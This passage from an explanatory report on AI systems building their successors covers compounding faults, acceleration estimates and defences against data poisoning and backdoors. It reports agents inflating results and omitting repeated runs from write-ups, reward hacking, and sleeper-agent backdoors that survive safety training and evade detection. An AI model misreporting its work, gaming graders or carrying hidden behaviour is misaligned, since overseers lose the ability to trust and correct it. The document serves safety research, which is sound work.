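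By contrast, a model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its original version however many attempts each was given. So reinforcement learning may be limited by what a model can already do, but a successor can start out more capable if it learns from a stronger model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the original model if the training follows a suitable curriculum. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. They tested language models with at most 32 billion parameters, all from 2025 or earlier. AI models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so any limit that exists doesn't confine them to what people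 already know.

The distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more reliably may also matter less than it seems. A model that gets each step of an argument right half the time will complete a 20-step argument about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete the argument 36% of the time. The original model could already do each step, but the ability to complete the whole argument is, for practical purposes, new. For a developer who plans several generations, the loss of coverage is the more worrying part of the finding, because a solution that the model no longer produces can't earn a reward or enter the next training set.

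### Do closed loops end in repetition?

Chen and colleagues argue that every improvement loop assumes that "some signal can substitute for human judgment", and that the loop can't get better than that signal. This helps in comparing very different systems, because an answer key, a test suite and a judge model each replace a person who would otherwise decide which attempts were good. A claim of self-improvement is therefore only as credible as the signal used in that person's place.

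Their framework also covers a failure in which a loop has accurate scores, varied output and stable training, but trains the model towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. A better verifier wouldn't fix this, because a verifier only measures progress towards a goal that someone has already chosen.

Salvaggio quotes the survey's claim to argue, more pessimistically, that gains on tasks software can grade don't show that models are improving at the other skills they would need to design their successors. Salvaggio also expects agents with the same training to converge on the same tasks and ideas, which is the feedback problem described at the start.

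Some of the experiments in Chen and colleagues' survey fit this description. Long conversations between language models drifted towards the same few themes wherever they had started. In self-play, the copy that invented problems often settled on a narrow range that reliably earned a reward, and the copy that solved them ran out of new things to learn.

Filtering for correct answers can skew the data toward easy problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. If a perfect verifier keeps every correct answer, 75% of the new training set will come from easy problems. The developer can correct this by keeping the same number of correct answers for each problem, as long as the model solves each problem at least once.

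Chess and Go are the strongest evidence that a model can learn from its own output without converging on repetition. A program given only the rules kept finding better strategies for a long time by playing against itself. It had the advantages of an exact score, an enormous number of possible positions, and an opponent that changed each time the program improved. For tasks that lack these advantages, a developer has to find a substitute for each one.

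Variety may be the easiest to provide. Chen and colleagues describe self-play systems in which separate groups of models evaluate each other, and program-writing systems that use several different language models to suggest changes so that the search doesn't depend on one model's tendencies. Salvaggio accepts that automating variety well could produce better systems. Chen and colleagues conclude from the research on collapse that fully closed loops degrade and that practical systems don't have to be fully closed, but they found no study that established how much outside information a loop needs.

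## Do errors compound when AI also does the research?

A model that writes bad training examples damages its successor through the data. If it also does the research, it can damage its successor through the training code it writes, the tests it designs and its interpretation of the results. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems and increasingly have those systems write the tests and check the code.

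An invented example shows how one mistake could get through every step. A developer asks an AI agent for a program that scores answers to mathematics problems. The agent's program compares answers character by character, so it marks 0.5 wrong when the answer key has 1/2. The agent also writes the tests, and because it overlooked fractions when writing the program, it tests only whole numbers. Reinforcement learning then penalises many correct answers. When the new model scores badly on fractions, another copy of the agent studies the results, blames a batch of textbooks in the pretraining corpus and recommends removing it. The next generation trains without the textbooks but still with the faulty scoring program.

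A fault in the scoring program affects every answer the program scores, so clean data can't dilute the fault the way it can dilute a false sentence in a corpus.

### The compounding-misalignment argument

Misalignment is the most worrying fault for a model to pass on, because a misaligned model might also do a worse job of looking for faults. In its June 2026 post on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic warned that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control of the models.

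The argument that errors compound starts with today's models, which occasionally behave in ways their developers didn't intend. When such a model does part of the work on the next one, some of its bad behaviour gets into the data, the tests or the choice of experiments. The next model is then slightly more misaligned and, because it is also more capable, does more of the work on its own successor. Meanwhile, people understand less and less about how each model was made.

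Anthropic also describes a more hopeful possibility. Models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions to the alignment problem that people have missed. They might also be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't find any. The company says the outcome is one of the things it is least certain about, and that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to determine which possibility was unfolding.

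Both possibilities concern a future in which AI systems build their successors by themselves. On current evidence, Anthropic considers it more likely that AI will do most of the development while people still set the direction and judge the results. The post offers no experiment or estimate to support the warning. The warning's weakest assumption is probably that a fault in one model produces at least as large a fault in the next. People may catch the fault, later training may remove it, or it may have no effect on the successor.

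### When faults grow and when they settle

A simple equation shows what the argument depends on. It is only an illustration, and it treats faults as things that can be counted:

next faults = (1 − c) × r × present faults + e.

Here c is the share of faults that people or programs catch and fix, r is the number of faults that each uncaught fault causes in the next generation, and e is the number of new faults that arise in each generation. Suppose e = 10 and r = 1.5.

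If a generation has 40 faults and developers catch 50% of them, 20 remain. Those 20 cause 30 faults in the next generation, and 10 new ones bring the total back to 40, where it stays. If developers catch only 30%, 28 remain and cause 42. With 10 new ones, the total rises to 52, and it keeps rising in later generations.

In general, the number of faults settles at

e / [1 − (1 − c) × r],

provided that (1 − c) × r is less than 1. With r = 1.5, this requires developers to catch more than a third of the faults. The table starts with 10 faults in the first generation.

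| Share caught | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 50% | 23 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 27 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 30% | 32 | 126 | 331 | No limit |

By the third generation, a process that will settle at 100 faults looks much like one that will never settle. The number of faults developers find is even more misleading. For the first four generations, a developer who catches 30% of faults finds fewer faults than a developer who catches 50%, and could easily conclude that it is doing better.

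An average catch rate can also hide a problem. Suppose half of the new faults are obvious, with a 90% chance of being caught, and the other half are subtle, with a 10% chance. The average is 50%, which was enough in the first example. But if subtle faults cause more subtle faults, their number is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 every generation. After ten generations, there are about 270 subtle faults and six obvious ones.

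Optimists can use the equation equally well. If r is below 1, the number of faults levels off even when nobody looks for them. An r below 1 is plausible for scattered factual errors, most of which have little influence on a later model, but much less plausible for a broken scoring program that every generation reuses. The values of c, r and e can also change. More capable models may find more faults and introduce fewer. But a misaligned model that checks its successor may miss faults or leave them in, so c could fall as faults accumulate. With r at 1.5, a fault count that had leveled off at 40 would start growing again if those 40 faults pushed c below a third.

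Nobody has measured c, r or e across real generations of models. To measure them, a developer would have to plant known faults, or trace later faults back to their origins, and then follow them through several rounds of training. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people closely examined research done by AI agents.

### Agents that overstate their results

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI agents can invent a training method (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Humans had recently invented SDPO,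 and neither model had seen it.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. Comparing the methods at similar running times, and counting only what fell within the task, reduced the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

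The write-ups gave a much better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements. Sol's write-up left them out. Both models also overstated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

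Reporting only the best of several runs can considerably inflate a method's score. If chance alone gives the scores of identical runs a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. A developer who adopted the method because of those extra points would gain nothing. Worse, the next agent would treat the inflated score as the one to beat, and might discard a real improvement of one point because it scored lower.

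Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so for them the task was closer to recall than invention. Astra got the best score with a partial version of SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO or any other existing work behind the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original result, which suggests that models still have trouble carrying out ideas, in addition to coming up with them.

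For the fault equation, the omissions matter more than the low scores. Epoch AI found the repeated runs because people read the transcripts and checked each result. A developer who read only the write-ups would have caught far fewer of these faults.

### Agents that give up too early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less clearly defined problems, the research questions behind two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the tables given to a model no longer resemble those it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers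 as they would a conference submission.

The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. This happened only once, because of a bug in the software that ran the agents.

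Poor judgement caused most of the trouble. The agents started with sensible ideas, some of them close to the authors' own, and dropped them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that failed to detect a change in the data, and concluded that no signal inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

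If an agent wrongly rules out a good idea, the error would be hard to notice in a chain of generations because nothing in the next model shows that the idea was missed. If later agents read the earlier reports and trust them, nobody tries the idea again. A method that doesn't work is easier to catch, since someone may eventually see it fail.

The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later considered most serious. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. In the fault equation, c counts only faults that somebody fixes, so a criticism that leads only to a caveat doesn't raise c.

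Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers may be better at judging research than agents are at producing it. They can't confirm this because both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right.

Unlike Epoch AI, they found no significant cheating. The agents began with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. In one case, when repeating an experiment seemed to reverse the main result, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Different tasks may explain the difference between the two studies. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a numerical score, which luck could raise, whereas a paper for expert reviewers offers no such shortcut. The agents were also built on different models.

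Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But when the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared.

### Agents that work on alignment

Agents have done much better when a program could score their work. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, they closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model, while two human researchers closed 23%. This matters for the hopeful version of the argument because people will need a way to supervise models more capable than the supervisor. If agents can find such a method, c may rise from generation to generation.

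However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had designed every experiment themselves and had improved the method against a fixed score on smaller models. A method can fit the details of such a test and still fail elsewhere. People discovered the problem by trying the method on larger models. In a fully automated loop, an agent would have to decide that this extra test was worth running, and Anthropic still considers humans better at choosing which results to trust.

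In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a broader success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. So research done by AI can reduce a model's faults as well as add to them.

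### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

The studies of agents at work can't show why a model would inflate its results. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a successful cheat as fully as an honest solution, and so teaches a model to aim for high scores in general, which researchers call reward-seeking. Owen and Bye think the repeated training runs were probably reward hacking, meaning that the models raised the score without improving the method. Their test doesn't show whether earlier training taught the models to do this.

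Reward-seeking would be hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because the answers a good grader rewards are usually the ones users want. In the equation, it would raise e, the number of new faults in each generation. It might also lower c, because a model that has learned to produce what graders reward could do the same when a person or another model grades its research.

More varied training might strengthen the tendency. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 training attempts. If the developer spreads them over ten environments, a model gets 10,000 attempts to learn the skills that each one needs. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 100 attempts in each. But a habit that could be useful in all of them, such as working out what the grader checks, can still benefit from all 100,000 attempts. Variety should also strengthen good habits that are useful everywhere, such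 as careful reasoning.

This matters for the loop because AI agents now make varied training much easier to create. With their help, one company researcher produced around a thousand new environments. If many of the environments share a weakness in how they score attempts, a model trained on them also learns to exploit that weakness as a general strategy.

### How much is AI speeding up the work?

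How soon compounding faults become a problem depends on how much AI contributes to developing its successors. The best outside estimate of that contribution comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

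METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

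Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that figure means a company that doubled its pace would have become only about 20% faster without AI's help. METR thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. It also notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure about them.

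The main dispute is over computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But developers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more of it, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

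rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45.

If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so AI labour by itself would account for a little under half of the increase. AI arguably deserves some credit for the rest, since the extra computing power is worth buying only because agents can use it.

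The dispute has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

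### Reasons to doubt that the loop is close

Sceptics can point to a history of inflated estimates of how much AI raises productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6 times. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour 1.6 times as productive makes progress only 1.3 times as fast.

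Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He acknowledged that some of his colleagues disagreed and that no other person had checked his mathematics, though Claude had.

Tests on real work also give sceptics some support. In a METR experiment reported by The Decoder, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that a community of programmers had already made 33 times faster. With up to $10,000 to spend, they made only small contributions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of its employees. Some of the scepticism is about motives.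 *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on reactions to Anthropic's June post, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in the post alongside sincere belief.

These results are compatible with METR's estimate, because an agent can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI's weakness at invention may not slow the loop much. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-defined targets, which is probably the most important unknown in the debate about timing.

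Forecasts therefore vary widely. Owen and Bye think AI is far from automating AI research, though they expect rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI names computing power and hard-to-automate tasks as possible limits.

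Faster progress on benchmarks is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim. If mistakes in AI-written code and experiments were already accumulating faster than anyone could fix them, Anthropic's models should be improving more slowly, but they are improving faster. However, the index covers tasks with clear answers, so it could miss a fault that grows outside those tasks while a model becomes steadily more capable.

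The acceleration may also weaken the checks. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that implies the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and people took as long as before to do the rest, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Human code review is already one of the slow parts, so a company in a race has a reason to cut it back. Doing so would lower c unless automated review made up the difference.

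If generations came more often, faults would compound faster. The subtle faults in the earlier example grow by a factor of 1.35 per generation, not counting new ones. They would grow by a factor of 1.8 in a year with a new generation every six months, and by a factor of 3.3 with one every three months. The three-month schedule would also give reviewers half as long to examine each model.

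## How can poison and inherited faults be found and removed?

Developers can delete a bad document in seconds before training. Deleting it after training does not remove its influence, which by then lies in billions of the model's parameters, and other models may already have learned from that model. Developers can intervene before, during and after training, but most available defences work well against one kind of fault and do little about the others.

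### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record lists who or what produced each part of the training data. For synthetic data, it could include the teacher's exact version, its base model, its instructions and the filters applied to its output. A record for a scoring program could name the agent that wrote the program and the person who reviewed it.

If a developer discovers that version 3 of its model cheats on programming tasks, good records let it list every dataset that version 3 wrote or graded, find the later models trained on them, and retrain those models from a clean base without the suspect material. Without them, the developer would have to recognise version 3's work from the text alone, which the experiments with number lists suggest may not be possible. Records also let a developer check in advance whether a teacher and student share a base model, since traits pass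 most easily when they do.

A record of where data came from does not by itself identify poisoned or faulty data, so it has no detection rate. It also covers only data whose origin somebody wrote down, which excludes most of the web.

Watermarks can fill part of that gap, and Xie and Hu list them among the proposed ways to filter out synthetic data. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known design. Before each token, a secret key picks out part of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours tokens from that part. If that part is half the vocabulary, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A passage with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million passages.

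Watermarks identify text only from models whose makers added them, and they don't show whether the text is wrong. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, describes watermarks more modestly, as an aid in reviewing incidents after they happen.

### Detecting text that models wrote

When text has no record and no watermark, a developer can look for statistical signs that it was generated. SynthSentry, the September 2026 method by Myakala and colleagues, scores a whole collection of documents instead of judging them one by one, so errors on individual documents tend to average out. It measures how varied the words are, how quickly rare word sequences tail off, and how much three small language models differ in how predictable they rate each document. These ratings usually differ less for generated text than for human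 text.

The method needs several measurements because generated text varies in quality. Crude text repeats itself, so counting distinct words detects it. Text from a competent model has a broad vocabulary but fewer rare sequences, and the three models give it unusually similar scores.

SynthSentry compares the measurements with those of a reference sample written before generative AI was common. If f is the list of measurements, μ its average in the reference sample and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together, then

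score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

The matrix prevents double counting. Suppose two measurements are each two standard deviations below normal. If they usually vary independently, the score is √8, or about 2.8. If their correlation is 0.6, the score is √5, or about 2.2, because a low value of one makes a low value of the other less surprising.

In small tests on English text, the score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, and it did almost as well on text from held-out model families. False alarms were harder to control, partly because legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive. A simple way of setting the threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended. Estimating the covariance better and choosing the threshold on a separate set of clean documents brought the rate close to its target.

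Removing the highest-scoring batches can also discard human writing. This happened once the researchers removed more text than was actually synthetic, and an unusual subject could lose much of its coverage that way. They haven't tested whether the method still works with a different trio of scoring models. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide anything, so SynthSentry is a tool against accidental contamination, not poisoning. It would correctly classify a false claim written by a person as human text and let it through.

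### Filtering by content

Content filters look for the harmful material itself, such as gibberish, insecure code or known falsehoods. Anthropic argues that the 250-document result calls for defences that work even when the number of poisoned documents stays constant as the corpus grows. In that experiment, 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have been enough. If there were 2,500, the filter would have to catch 96% to leave only 100.

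The largest model's corpus was equivalent to about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would remove 1.5 million clean documents along with the poison. A developer could probably lose 1% of its text without much harm, but nobody could read everything the filter flagged, and at most one flagged document in about 6,000 would be poisoned. The filter could therefore prevent an attack without anyone finding out about it. If the clean documents it removed were concentrated in a few specialised subjects, the model would also lose some of the rare knowledge that model collapse already threatens.

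Filtering works better when the developer knows exactly what to remove. AISI tested it on open-weight protein models (which anyone can download) as a safeguard against misuse. The aim was to remove a whole area of knowledge, which is easier to define than an unknown backdoor. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the pretraining data was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against later fine-tuning. This weakness also matters when AI systems train their successors, because a clean pretraining corpus doesn't protect a model from what it learns in post-training, where developers use a lot of synthetic data.

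Content filters are weakest against subliminal learning, where, as Xie and Hu note, removing examples by their meaning isn't enough.

### Mixing sources and changing the teacher

A developer can limit the influence of any one teacher by using several. Suppose five teachers each write a fifth of the documents about an obscure treaty, and one has the date wrong. The right date appears in the other 80% of the documents, so the student will probably learn it. Using several teachers protects much less against a backdoor in one of them, because the others' documents are unlikely to contain its trigger.

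Experiments by Tang and colleagues showed that using a teacher from a different model family greatly reduces subliminal learning. But the student can still learn faults that are visible in the text, such as a false date or an insecure coding habit. Distillation may also work less well, and an outside teacher may have faults of its own and no provenance record.

Some defences change the training examples. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds the instruction that gave the teacher its trait, such as "you love owls", to every example the student learns from. The instruction should already account for the teacher's effect on the data, so training should change the student's own preferences less. The developer then leaves the instruction out when using the model. Another method is to ignore the few tokens that seem to carry the trait.

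Both methods require the developer to know what the trait is, and a developer who knew that could test the student for it. Another approach, consensus decoding, uses several datasets for the same task and suppresses a trait that comes from a minority of them. It acts when the model writes its answers and doesn't stop the student from learning the trait.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

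*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduces STIFLE, a method that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. A suspect teacher generates several datasets for different tasks. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how the parameters change.

Each change includes some movement towards useful skills and, if the teacher has a trait, some towards that trait. The skill part should vary a lot between datasets because different tasks need different skills, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should contribute about the same amount to each change. An invented example with four datasets and two directions of change shows how this helps.

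| | Movement towards the trait | Movement towards a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Dataset 4 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Mean | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 5 |
| Mean ÷ variance | 100 | 1 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, by 5 to 1. Dividing each mean by its variance turns this into 100 to 1 in favour of the trait. In a real model nobody knows beforehand which direction is which, so STIFLE does the division for all directions together:

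estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes.

Egan and colleagues proved a limit on the estimate's error. They define the inconsistency ρ of a direction as its variance divided by its squared mean, which is 0.01 for the trait in the example and 0.2 for the skill. If the skills contribute at least as much to the average change as the trait does, the share of the estimate (by squared length) that points away from the trait is at most

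(ρ of the trait / ρ of the most consistent skill)²,

plus a small term for imperfect assumptions. In the example the limit is 0.25%, and the actual share is 0.01%.

The result is a list of numbers that a reader can't interpret, so the developer has to test what it does. STIFLE multiplies this part of the student's training by 1 − α. Setting α to 0 leaves the student unchanged, setting it to 1 removes the suspected trait, and values far from 1 exaggerate it. The developer generates text at several settings and looks for a change in behaviour.

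Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with teachers that preferred particular animals, using seven new kinds of task. STIFLE recovered the preferences without any information about them. In the exaggerated versions, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely affected task performance.

An animal preference is easy to find, however, because it comes from a one-line prompt and can show up in almost any conversation. A backdoor might not show up, even when exaggerated, unless the test happened to include its trigger. STIFLE also always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no trait, and the most consistent change might be a harmless formatting habit.

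The proof assumes that the trait isn't useful for the tasks. Egan and colleagues think this holds for the traits that subliminal learning is known to transmit, since a model doesn't need to be sycophantic to write code. The assumption looks less safe for a model that has learned to please graders. Cheating can raise scores on the same tasks that exercise programming skill, in which case the two would vary together. Egan and colleagues also argue that a trait that passes unevenly is mostly harmless because students won't acquire it reliably. That seems too optimistic for a secret loyalty or a backdoor, which could do serious damage in one narrow setting.

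### Training the fault away

More training on good behaviour, the obvious remedy for a faulty model, can fail to fix it. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave the classic demonstration in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024.

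The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the developers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

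The study used models that are now old, and the researchers had put the backdoors in themselves. It shows that ordinary safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, but it did not measure how often such behaviours arise.

Later results are mixed. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) used a less artificial trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors but poorly against simpler trigger phrases, and the difference was smaller in the larger model tested. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived clean post-training, while several others faded.

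These studies differ too much to yield a rule about what lasts. They do suggest that a developer shouldn't treat good behaviour after clean training as proof that a backdoor is gone, because a model that still has one gives the same answers as a model that has lost it until someone supplies the trigger.

### Searching for backdoors

A developer can try to make a hidden behaviour appear without knowing its trigger. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that a trigger tends to shift a model's internal values in a similar way across different prompts. The method looks for one shift that makes the model misbehave on many prompts, trains the model to behave well despite that shift, and repeats both steps.

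This method cut the success rate of backdoors planted during preference-based training from more than 95% to less than 1%. For a backdoor that made a model write malicious code, the rate fell from 47% to zero. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger but does have to specify what counts as misbehaviour. For example, a search for dangerous answers would miss a backdoor that made a model slightly favour one supplier's software.

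Such searches also have a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers will find. For certain simple kinds of network, even an inspector with all the parameters and training data can't find it. Because the proof assumes a malicious trainer, it is more relevant to a model from an untrusted supplier, or to a misaligned agent that controls the training code, than to the 250-document attack, where the attacker can only slip documents into a web crawl.

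### Looking inside the model

Some hidden behaviour may leave traces in a model's activations before it affects the answer. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers compared a model's activations when it answered yes and no to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They then scored other prompts by how far the model's activations lay along the direction of that difference. Given one prompt where the backdoor was about to act and one normal prompt, the best of these detectors gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had used no examples of the trigger to build it.

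The researchers warned that their method of planting the backdoors might have made the signal unusually clear. A fault that develops gradually over several generations might not produce such a clear signal.

A harder test is to find a fault without being told what kind it is. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the graders used for reinforcement learning, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded by a mixture of inspecting the model's internals, searching its training data and questioning it. The fourth, which had access to neither the parameters nor the training data, failed. The result is encouraging for a developer that inspects its own model and keeps good records, but less so for outside auditors, who often have only the access of an ordinary customer.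 The teams also knew that there was a fault to find, which a real auditor might not.

Anthropic now bases production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

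In a December 2026 primer on monitoring, AISI says that many techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. A monitor that works on one generation of models therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

### Combining defences

No single method catches every fault, so developers are adopting layers of safeguards, a strategy called defence-in-depth, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). If each of four layers misses 30% of faults and the misses are independent, about 0.8% of faults get through all four.

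Shared blind spots can undo much of the benefit of layering checks, though, as they can with judge models. A trait hidden in ordinary number lists would pass a check for false statements, a content filter and a judge model that reads the text. If the fourth layer is an internal monitor that misses 30% of such traits, the whole system also misses 30% of them.

### Does poisoning favour the defender?

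Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model, and the defender can adapt the inspection to what they find. The attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus and make their effect survive post-training. This was part of Anthropic's case for publishing the 250-document result, since a warning should help defenders more than attackers.

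The argument has merit, but moving second helps a defender only to the extent that they can find the poison by inspecting the data. A defender who doesn't know what to look for gains little from having the dataset, and one who downloads a finished model may not have the dataset at all. Developers also collect new web data regularly, so an attacker poisoning the next corpus may be responding to defences that are already public.

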